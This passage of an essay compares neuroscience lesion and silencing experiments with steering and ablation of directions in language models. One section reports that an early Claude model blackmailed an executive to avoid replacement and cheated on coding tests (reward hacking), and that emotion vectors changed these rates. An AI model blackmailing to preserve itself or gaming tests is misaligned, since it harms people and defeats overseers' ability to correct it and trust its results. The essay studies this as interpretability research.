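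In one rat that went through both procedures, muscimol disrupted its movements, but 10 days after a permanent lesion it performed as well as before. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the researchers concluded the drug had shut down several circuits, including some the rats needed to press the lever.

The researchers could trace these effects more closely in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which helps to generate the timing of the song. Birds with Nif lesions sang normally when they started singing again two days later. When muscimol was used to silence Nif instead, birds sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were disorganised and resembled those of birds without HVC. Injecting the same amount of the drug closer to HVC had no effect, so leakage into HVC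 did not explain the disorganised songs.

Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. The birds did not need to practise to recover, and the timing of HVC's activity improved mostly at night. A computer model of HVC recovered in a similar way when each neuron could become easier to activate after losing its usual input.

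The muscimol result showed that Nif was necessary in a limited sense. On the day of the injection, the birds could not sing normally without its input. But Nif was permissive, in Anderson and Sternberg's terms. The result didn't show that Nif stored the song or generated its timing, because HVC could function without Nif once it had adjusted.

Some researchers treat recovery from a permanent lesion as a sign that an area's role was permissive. Slonina and colleagues are more cautious, because an animal can also recover when other circuits learn to do what an instructive area did. Otchy and colleagues could largely rule out relearning because their animals recovered without practising. Most lesion studies can't rule it out. The first monkey with an MT lesion, for example, practised every day.

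Animals may also find another way to do the task. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to distinguish rising tones from falling ones after losing their auditory cortex. They did very badly when both tones covered the same frequencies, but the loss had only a mild effect when the frequencies partly overlapped, because the first or last frequency was then enough to identify the tone.

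Permanent lesions can also exaggerate an area's importance. Destroying the primary auditory cortex makes the part of the thalamus that sends it signals degenerate too, so the animal's deficits reflect the loss of both. Sudden silencing avoids this degeneration, but it leaves connected areas no time to adjust.

Ablating a direction in a language model is more like sudden silencing than a lesion. The weights stay fixed, so later layers cannot gradually adapt as HVC did, although self-repair can sometimes compensate within the same run. If ablation stops a behaviour, later layers may have failed because they received an unfamiliar input, even if the direction carried no information about the behaviour.

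### One hemisphere covering for the other

Compensation can also happen within a single trial. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before licking left or right. While a mouse waits, cells in its premotor cortex fire in a pattern that predicts which way it will lick. The researchers briefly silenced this area with light during the wait.

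When researchers silenced one hemisphere, the pattern disappeared there and quickly returned after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the cells started firing again, but the information about the planned direction did not return. When only one was silenced, the active hemisphere had apparently restored the plan in the other. Neuroscience News' *Left or Right?* reports that each hemisphere contained about equal numbers of cells for leftward and rightward movements, so each had the information needed to restore the plan.

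Li and colleagues also cut the fibres connecting the two hemispheres and found that each could maintain a plan without the other. Much as in an OR gate, either one was enough, so silencing the area in only one hemisphere made it look unnecessary. They had to silence it in both to show that the mice depended on it.

Silencing two neighbouring areas together can reveal the same kind of redundancy. Slonina and colleagues describe a study in which researchers cooled the primary auditory cortex and an adjacent area called the dorsal zone. Cooling either one impaired the animals' ability to locate sounds, but the large deficit that earlier studies had attributed to the primary area appeared only when the researchers cooled both. The earlier studies had probably silenced some of the dorsal zone by accident.

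These experiments worked because the researchers knew which second area to test. Twenty candidate areas form 190 pairs to silence, and 8,192 candidate directions form more than 33 million pairs, so nobody can find every backup by testing all combinations.

### Command neurons

Biologists had already argued about whether a single cell should have to pass both tests. In 1964, Wiersma and Ikeda used the term "command" for nerve cells in crayfish that, when stimulated, produced a coordinated movement of the swimmerets, the small limbs under the abdomen. Other researchers later applied the term to many cells that could trigger a behaviour, often without checking whether the animal needed them to perform it.

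Kupfermann and Weiss proposed a stricter definition in 1978. Researchers should first record how the cell fires when a stimulus produces the behaviour. To show that the cell is necessary, they should then remove it and find that the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour. To show that it is sufficient, they should make it fire in its normal pattern and find that the whole behaviour follows. Requiring the normal pattern excludes cells that trigger the behaviour only when they fire much more strongly than usual.

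Few cells passed the test of being both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. One of the best candidates was the crayfish's lateral giant neuron, which triggers a fast flip of the tail. In 1981, Olson and Krasne prevented it from firing and found that a tap on the abdomen no longer produced this flip. But the cell is necessary for only one type of escape, because other circuits produce slower tail flips.

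The Mauthner cell in fish is a more typical case. Fish have one on each side of the brain, and a single signal from it can start a fast turn away from danger. In 1999, Katharine Liu and Joseph Fetcho killed the Mauthner cells in young zebrafish with a laser. The fish were slower to escape a touch near the tail, but still responded quickly to a stimulus near the head. When the researchers also killed two similar pairs of cells, the fast response to the head stimulus disappeared too. The Mauthner cells therefore failed the necessity test for the head stimulus, although they probably helped produce the response.

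Kupfermann and Weiss called a group of cells a command system if the group as a whole is both necessary and sufficient, even if no single cell is. This solves the problem of backups, but adding cells to a group makes it more likely to pass both tests, and the whole nervous system would pass. It is more useful to find the smallest group that passes, though there may be several.

### Removing transistors from a chip

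In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether common neuroscience methods could explain a system that engineers already understood completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

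Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected one or two games. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for Space Invaders, and others showed the opposite pattern, which is a double dissociation. A neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong circuit.

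The chip has no circuit dedicated to a single game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits or storing one, and every game is built from these operations. A transistor can still be necessary for only one game if that game uses an operation that the others don't use during the test.

The usual problems with lesions don't explain the mistake, because the simulation removed exactly one transistor and left the others intact, and the chip could not relearn or recover. Each necessity result was true for the game and starting conditions tested, but it didn't show what the transistor did.

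Critics could object, with some justification, that Jonas and Kording removed the wrong parts (single transistors) and tested the wrong behaviours (whole games). If they had disabled the entire adder, the group of transistors that performs addition, and tested the chip on individual instructions, they would have seen addition fail while other operations continued to work. But they could have chosen that experiment only because they already knew that the chip had an adder and where it was.

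## Experiments that add a direction to a model

The motion experiment in MT was convincing because recordings predicted what stimulating each site would do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar design on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions that correspond to emotions, measured how active each one was on prompts about different activities, and then added the directions to see whether the model's preferences changed.

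### Emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers recorded the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The "desperate" vector therefore captures how stories about desperation differ from other emotional stories, not from neutral text.

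To reduce unintended differences, they also recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. They think some unintended differences probably remain, but the vectors do respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose changes. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

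For the preference experiment, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between every pair in both orders, making 4,032 choices, which the researchers converted into Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players. They also asked the model about each activity separately and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing it. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

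They then steered half of the activities with 35 of the vectors, adding each vector only on the words describing those activities. They added it at several middle layers with a strength of 0.5, meaning that it was half as long as the average activation at that layer. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, or 15% of the time after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation measured without steering predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85).

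All the vectors had the same relative strength, so differences in strength can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. However, the 35 vectors are not independent tests. The main way the emotion vectors differ from one another correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, so a single direction from unpleasant to pleasant could produce most of the 0.85 correlation. The experiment is good evidence that something like pleasantness affects the model's choices, but much weaker evidence that the "blissful" vector has an effect of its own.

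### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises two tests of harmful behaviour in which the researchers also steered the model. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, although the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

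The other test used programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Again, adding the "desperate" direction increased this behaviour and adding the "calm" direction reduced it.

The "desperate" vector was also active without steering. It spiked as the model reasoned about how little time was left and decided on blackmail. In a programming task, it rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution had passed the tests. Craver's test for parts of a mechanism requires this kind of observation, which many steering studies lack.

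The opposite effects of the "desperate" and "calm" vectors may not be fully independent. Sofroniew and colleagues estimated which words each vector makes more or less likely, and "desperate" was among the words that the "calm" vector suppressed most. If the two vectors partly point in opposite directions, adding "calm" is partly the same edit as subtracting "desperate".

To reduce an emotion in these tests, the researchers subtracted its vector rather than ablating it. Subtracting "calm" produced especially extreme responses, and subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, but neither result shows what the model does when an emotion direction is absent. To support the claim that blackmail depends on "desperate", researchers would have to ablate that vector and see how much of the original 22% blackmail rate remained. They compared the steered results with the unsteered model, with activities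 left unsteered, and with other emotion vectors. These comparisons help separate the effects of different emotions, but they don't show how much adding a random vector of the same size would change the blackmail rate.

Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" direction increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail might wrongly conclude that a large amount of anger makes the model behave better. As with the stimulated rats, the edit may affect something broader than the behaviour being scored.

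The cheating results also suggest that two edits can produce the same behaviour in different ways. Subtracting "calm" increased cheating about as much as adding "desperate" did. After the subtraction, the model's text was full of outbursts in capital letters, but with "desperate" added, the text was sometimes composed and methodical.

*Gemotions*, a project on Hugging Face, repeated the blackmail test on Google's Gemma 4 31B. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. All three changes go the expected way but are small. If each rate came from 100 runs, differences of about 5 points would often occur by chance.

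Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on these internal representations. They don't claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even this label goes too far, because emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while the vectors only modulate what the model writes. This is a reasonable objection to the name, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that adding the vectors changes the model's choices.

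### Controls for specificity

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses emotion vectors built from images to steer models that process both images and text. Adding a vector made the matching emotion more likely in the model's answer and the other five emotions less likely on average. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same length did not reproduce this pattern.

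Raj tested seven behaviours in four models and also found a large advantage for learned vectors over controls. The learned vectors changed the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average effect of each kind of control was close to zero. In free writing, steering failed most clearly on hallucination. The average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether Raj added the hallucination vector or subtracted it.

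In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) matched vectors by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text, as Raj did in the strictest of those controls, rather than by length. They tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes, using 320 controls of each of three kinds. The learned vector had an effect of 4.23 on their scale.

| Kind of control | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the learned vector | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
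|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mix of the activations' eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Learned vector recomputed with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The last column gives the controls' cosine similarity to the learned vector, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Random directions were nearly perpendicular to the learned vector, yet the top 5% had more than half of its effect.

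Swapping labels at random often fails to remove what the pairs of examples have in common. Suppose the difference within every pair is exactly v. If 70 pairs keep their labels and 58 have them swapped, the differences add up to 12v instead of 128v, but scaling the total to full strength gives v again. Real pairs are less uniform, so the controls only partly resembled the learned vector. Controls that resembled it more tended to have larger effects (a rank correlation of 0.94), and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.80. The learned vector did not clearly beat these controls by the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. This is weak evidence against the learned vector, because the best controls closely resembled it.

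Raj made label-shuffled controls in the same way, so individual controls could have steered strongly in opposite directions and still had an average effect of nearly zero. Reporting the cosine of each control would show whether this happened.

A vector can outperform every random control and still be named for the wrong trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tests vectors for five personality traits, including autonomy and deference. Each vector mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user, regardless of the trait it was named for. Because all five vectors had real effects, only a comparison between traits could have shown this.

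### Editing a value that the model uses

Even a vector with a specific effect may not correspond to anything the model does without steering. Shih and colleagues compared ordinary steering with an edit that changed a value the model was using in its computation.

Researchers trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the new state after each one. One version of the task has the same structure as turning and flipping a square card. A quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where it would be if the flip came first. So the model has to track one bit that depends on the order of the moves, as well as counting them.

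The researchers changed this bit in the activation at the token where the model had written it, but left the token itself unchanged. They calculated the edit from the average activations for the bit's two values, so its size was natural for the model. If the model uses the bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state. The researchers scored only cases where the edited and original states lead to different answers.

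The model followed the edited state in 91% of cases in the card-like version and 80% in the other version. Similar edits along random directions succeeded in about 2% of cases. A second model, Mistral 7B, followed the edited state in 94% and 93% of cases.

An edit that only favoured one answer might also do well on this test. To rule that out, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, and the model's answers changed to match. They also copied the activation from another run in which the bit already had the new value but the next answer was different. The model usually applied the current move (90% and 80% of cases) instead of repeating the answer from the other run. Later steps evidently used the edited bit and updated it by the rules of the task. Shih and colleagues call a value that works like this a register.

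### Function vectors and natural scale

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a kind of task vector. To make one for translation, they gave a model ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new English word. They also made a shuffled prompt that matched the same translations with the wrong words. They inserted the outputs of attention heads from the correct prompt into the shuffled one and selected the heads that most improved the answer. The function vector is the average output of these heads over 45 correct prompts.

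Adding a similar vector for the state-tracking task produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But the vector was more than twice as long as the register edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the register edit used. Adding it was clearly a different edit, though later layers might still convert the vector into a change in the register.

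In the main comparison, Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translated English into Spanish. The researchers measured how much each edit to the shuffled prompt raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with the one from the correct prompt, and defined the effect as 1.

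| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activations at all these layers (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the natural change, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
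| Add an average of natural changes from other prompts, enlarged likewise | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Add another task's vector at the same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Add a random direction at the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" here means the typical length of the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer and token, which was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.80 and 20.22. At full size they produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect. At natural size they produced almost none of it, and copying the model's own activation at that one layer also produced almost none. In these two cases, steering worked without recreating the state that the correct prompt produces there.

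Later layers may respond to small and large pushes in the same way, even though the effect at natural size is near zero. If the effect were proportional to size, Qwen's 0.544 would shrink to 0.544/77, or about 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. Llama's would shrink to about 0.03, compared with the measured 0.017. These small effects are uncertain, but they suggest that the model's own change at this place contributes little to the answer.

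One reason may be that the researchers added the vector early, at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, while the heads that supplied it are in the middle or later layers. The model may not have produced much of this signal by then, so the vector could resemble an internal state that normally appears later. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out a task state at other tokens or layers, or one spread over several activations.

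The last four rows show how much Llama and Qwen differed in selectivity. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one. The researchers warn against treating this as a general difference between the two models. They tested one task at one layer in each model, chose the task and layer because steering worked there, and used different steering strengths.

Another experiment gave the possible answers arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the new labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The vector's effect did not switch with the labels, so the vector was not simply a signal for "the correct answer".

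A similar question about size applies to the emotion vectors. At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the whole activation, most of which may have nothing to do with emotion. That could be many times the usual difference between a calm moment and a desperate one. It would be better to compare the added vector with how much the activation's component along "desperate" changes when the unsteered model runs into trouble.

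*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls a vector that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle". Showing that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses requires further evidence, such as the register tests.

### Can many vectors have the same effect?

In Qwen, several different vectors improved the answer by similar amounts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a general problem, so behaviour can never show which direction a model uses for a concept. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

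change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how each output score responds to each number in the activation. If later layers ignore some direction u, then Ju = 0, and J(v + βu) = Jv for any β. Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect as v.

The mathematics is correct wherever such ignored directions exist. To show that it matters in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to v and compared the results of steering with v and with the altered vector. They tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in one Llama and one Qwen model. Classifier scores for the two sets of outputs differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the researchers treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

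However, every altered vector still contains all of v. In the two-number example, v is (3, 4), and a perpendicular vector of the same length is (−4, 3). Their sum is (−1, 7), whose component along r is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5, the same as for v. The experiment would give the same result if v alone were responsible for the trait. It shows that the trait scores barely respond to the added part, but not that anything can replace v. To test that, the researchers would need a vector with v removed.

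Adding a perpendicular vector changed the output a good deal, but in ways that the trait classifiers mostly didn't detect. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. In Llama, the further movement was between 54% and 84% as large as the effect of steering.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the output further than adding a perpendicular vector did. This is expected, because the replacement also removes v. If removing v and adding the random vector cause unrelated changes of equal size, together they move the output √2 times as far as either one alone. The ratio would then be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

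Their comparison of two extraction methods is more relevant, because neither vector was made from the other. One was the usual difference in means, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. However, two vectors that have little effect would also give similar scores, so the result is convincing only for traits where each vector clearly changes the output compared with no steering.

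In another test, the difference between v and the altered vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. But they divide the difference by the spread of the scores, so more noise should usually make the result smaller.

They are right that behaviour alone does not identify a unique direction, but their main experiment adds little support for this claim. Shih and colleagues' results for Qwen are better evidence. However, those results cover only one task, and those vectors may overlap too.

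### Readable variables that do not steer

Adding a direction that accurately tracks a variable sometimes doesn't change a model's behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026) report such a case in *Representation Without Control*. It is based on a finding that gamblers take more risk while a loss exists only on paper and less once they have settled it. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, they computed a direction that separates settled outcomes from open ones, then tested it on new pairs of prompts, each with one settled and one open outcome. The settled prompt had the larger component along the direction in 91% of pairs, and in 81% of pairs that asked the model to make a risky choice.

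They then added the direction at one layer, at the last token, on 648 prompts that asked for a bet or investment and a level of risk. The median change was zero at every strength. On average, bets rose by about 12 francs at strength −50 and by 15 at +100, so reversing the sign did not reverse the effect.

Walsh and Barkett think the direction probably tracks the meaning of the prompt without influencing the choice of numbers. They doubt that the push was too weak, because even a weak push should have had opposite effects when its direction was reversed. This argument is not decisive, because Shih and colleagues' function vectors had less than 2% of the reference effect at natural size, and an effect that small could easily disappear when the answer is a whole number.

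There was also little evidence that the edit changed the variable. When the researchers asked the model directly whether outcomes were settled, a push of +100 raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and a push of −100 lowered it to 12%. Without steering, the model was right only 52% of the time. These weak results make the lack of change in the bets hard to interpret, because the model may ignore the variable when it bets, or the edit may have barely altered the variable.

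Steering can also fail because of which tokens the vector is added to. In the study of five personality traits, adding the autonomy vector only while the model wrote its answer had no clear effect, but adding it only while the model read the prompt had a substantial one. If the researchers had tried only adding it during the answer, they might have concluded that the vector didn't influence the behaviour.

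In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could identify with perfect accuracy which of two answers was true from the model's activations, but small pushes along the corresponding direction had no effect in two of the settings tested. One possible explanation is that a fixed push could help when one answer is true and hurt when the other is, leaving the average unchanged. The researchers found that pushing in either direction did not work for one of the two answers, which rules out this explanation for that answer but not for the other.

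Sometimes a readable direction tracks a different variable from the one it is named after. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied a Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. They probed it just before it mentioned a wrong option, when it had not yet named its eventual answer. One probe identified the option it was about to mention with 97% accuracy, but another identified the final answer with only 22% accuracy, close to chance. A direction that seems to show what the model has decided may therefore only show what it is about to write. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but their method failed its validity check, and they drew no causal conclusion from it.

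Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors that produce the correct output even though the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to earlier layers, doesn't detect that output at any layer. For some tasks, more flexible probes also fail to detect it. A researcher who steered only with variables that a probe can read would miss these vectors.

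A failed addition is more informative when the same kind of edit works somewhere else. Shih and colleagues tried their register edit on the original Qwen model and on a version trained to give only the final state. In both, a probe could read the bit perfectly, because it was the written token itself, but editing the bit left the next answer at chance. The same method redirected a third model, trained to write every state, in 80% to 91% of cases, so it is reasonable to conclude that the first two models were not using the bit at that point.

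## Experiments that remove a direction from a model

An ablation can test whether a model needs a particular direction or whether it needs the information that direction carries, but researchers often treat these as the same claim. They differ because a model can hold the same information along more than one direction, so it may need the information without needing any single direction. When Jalal-Kamali ablated the derail direction, derails became less common, but Llama may have lost either its only record that a request was slightly off or just one of several.

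### A direction and the information it carries

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much information an ablation removes, using small models trained on tasks with exact answers. In the parity task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are still open. Jiang trained a probe (a linear classifier that predicts the answer from the activations at one layer), ablated the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the ablated activations.

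The new probe worked as well as the old one. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. For a Mamba model, which updates a running memory instead of using attention, accuracy on the parity task went from 0.987 to 0.988. Jiang repeated the test on 60 trained models, and accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of them.

Jiang explains this with an example. Suppose y is either 0 or 1, and the model stores it twice, so the activation is h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, ablating its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If later layers read the first number, the model also fails, even though y is still there. If they read the second number instead, the model's output doesn't change, even if it couldn't do the task without y.

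Ablating a single direction can show that a model needs that direction, but not that it needs the information the direction carries. Jiang's conclusion that such an ablation is not a test of necessity is therefore too strong when applied to the direction itself. On the bracket task, ablating the probe's direction reduced the small models' accuracy by nearly a third, while ablating random directions with a similar amount of variation reduced it by at most 0.4%. Later layers evidently relied on the probe's direction in particular, which may be all that someone who wants to control a model needs to know.

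A near-zero drop in accuracy can be even less informative, because the ablation may have removed almost nothing. This happened in a larger Mamba model, where activations varied no more along the probe's parity direction than along a random one. The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. On the bracket task, ablating that model's probe direction reduced its accuracy above chance by 46% at layer 19, but by less than 1% at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

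### Erasing a variable

To test whether a model needs the information, a researcher has to remove every direction from which a linear classifier could read it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to read the variable from the activations.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses.
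3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and project out its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Remove all these directions while the model runs, and measure its behaviour.

In the two-number example, one round removes the first number and the next removes the second, leaving (0, 0).

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, an older Google model that predicted the right word 94.1% of the time in their test. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced this accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A classifier could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing that information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may have used it only in earlier layers.

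Jiang used the same method on two larger models, Mamba-130M and a transformer called Pythia-160M, after training them on the parity task. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

For example, a model that falls from 98% to 64% when chance is 50% has a relative drop of 34/48, or 0.71.

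| Model | Ablating the probe's direction | Erasing the subspace | Removing a random subspace of equal size | Accuracy of a new probe after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.0002 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Judging by the single-direction results, neither model needs the information. Erasure suggests that both depend on it heavily.

Jiang made these edits in the last few layers, and the variable, parity, was the answer the model had to give. A model can't report the parity if its last layers have lost it, so removing it was almost certain to cause a large drop. The experiment is a good check on the method because single-direction ablation suggested the wrong conclusion in a case where the right one was nearly certain. It is weaker evidence about variables that are not the model's output, such as whether a request is harmful.

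The sizes of the drops are also uncertain. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Across both tasks, only 4 of the 16 erasures reduced a new probe to chance performance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause. They are lower bounds only if the damage comes from losing the variable, and the deleted directions may have carried other information the model needed. A random subspace controls for the number of directions removed, but not for how much of the activation they account for.

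Removing too many directions makes the comparison with random directions less useful. In the small transformer trained on the bracket task, activations had only 128 dimensions. Erasing 100 targeted directions lowered relative accuracy by 0.93, but erasing 100 random directions also lowered it by 0.59. With 32 directions, the drops were 0.83 and 0.04, which is much clearer evidence that the targeted directions mattered.

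One small Mamba model performed as well as before on the parity task, even though the erasure had apparently worked. After 23 directions had been removed, a new probe had an accuracy of 0.514, where chance was 0.5. This is puzzling because the edit was at the last layer, which in the larger Mamba model is followed only by a rescaling step and the output step. If the same is true of the small model, it must have used information that the probe missed.

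Erasure removes only the information that a linear classifier can detect. Suppose y is 1 when two numbers have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 when their signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so the method has no direction to remove, but a later layer could still compute y by comparing the signs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) recommends testing for such remaining information by training nonlinear classifiers on the activations after erasure. Jiang found that a nonlinear probe outperformed a linear one by less than one percentage point at the main layers, but that comparison used intact activations, so it doesn't show what remains after erasure.

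### Directions made by subtracting averages

Most steering studies use a difference in means instead of a probe's direction, so Jiang's objection applies less directly to them. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Ablating the difference between two averages makes them equal, because they differ only along the removed direction.

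In the example with h = (y, y), the averages of h for y = 0 and y = 1 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their difference points along (1, 1), and ablating that direction turns both averages into (0, 0). Jiang's probe direction was (1, 0), and ablating it leaves averages of (0, 0) and (0, 1), which a new probe can still tell apart.

Ablating a difference in means therefore erases a yes-or-no variable, but only at the layer and on the examples used to compute the direction. The difference between the averages may point in a different direction at other layers, so projecting one direction out at all 80 layers of Llama, for example, doesn't guarantee erasure at every layer. *LEACE* instead works through the layers in order and computes a new edit for each one, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

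The theorem's "no better" refers specifically to the losses that researchers minimise when they train a classifier. If the component along some direction is 0, 0 and 3 in one class and 1, 1 and 1 in the other, both classes average 1, but the second has the higher value in two-thirds of pairs with one example from each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear score can still carry information in this way. Training a new probe on fresh prompts is a quick way to find out how much remains.

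*LEACE* also limits side effects by deriving the edit that makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary projection is the same edit if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. In the earlier two-number example, even the answered requests had an average component of 2.2 along the refusal direction, so the first condition did not hold.

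### When removal damages too much

An edit can also make a variable look necessary by damaging the model in some other way. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT study with three erasure methods: iterative nullspace projection, the edit from *LEACE*, and mean projection, which removes one direction per class, found by subtracting averages. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any edit. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions.

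| Erased variable | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the variable in two of the three cases. To erase grammatical relations, the method made 779 projections in a space with 768 dimensions, so it left very little of the activation intact. Mean projection and LEACE needed 41. All three methods reduced a new probe's accuracy to between 10% and 14%, close to the 11% from guessing. They removed about the same readable information, but the model's performance fell by 85 percentage points with nullspace projection, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so most of the 85-point drop had nothing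 to do with grammatical relations.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step, a check that Elazar and colleagues had introduced. If an edit removes only the labels, returning them should restore performance. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after nullspace projection. Retraining can itself improve the model, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the recovery in any one method.

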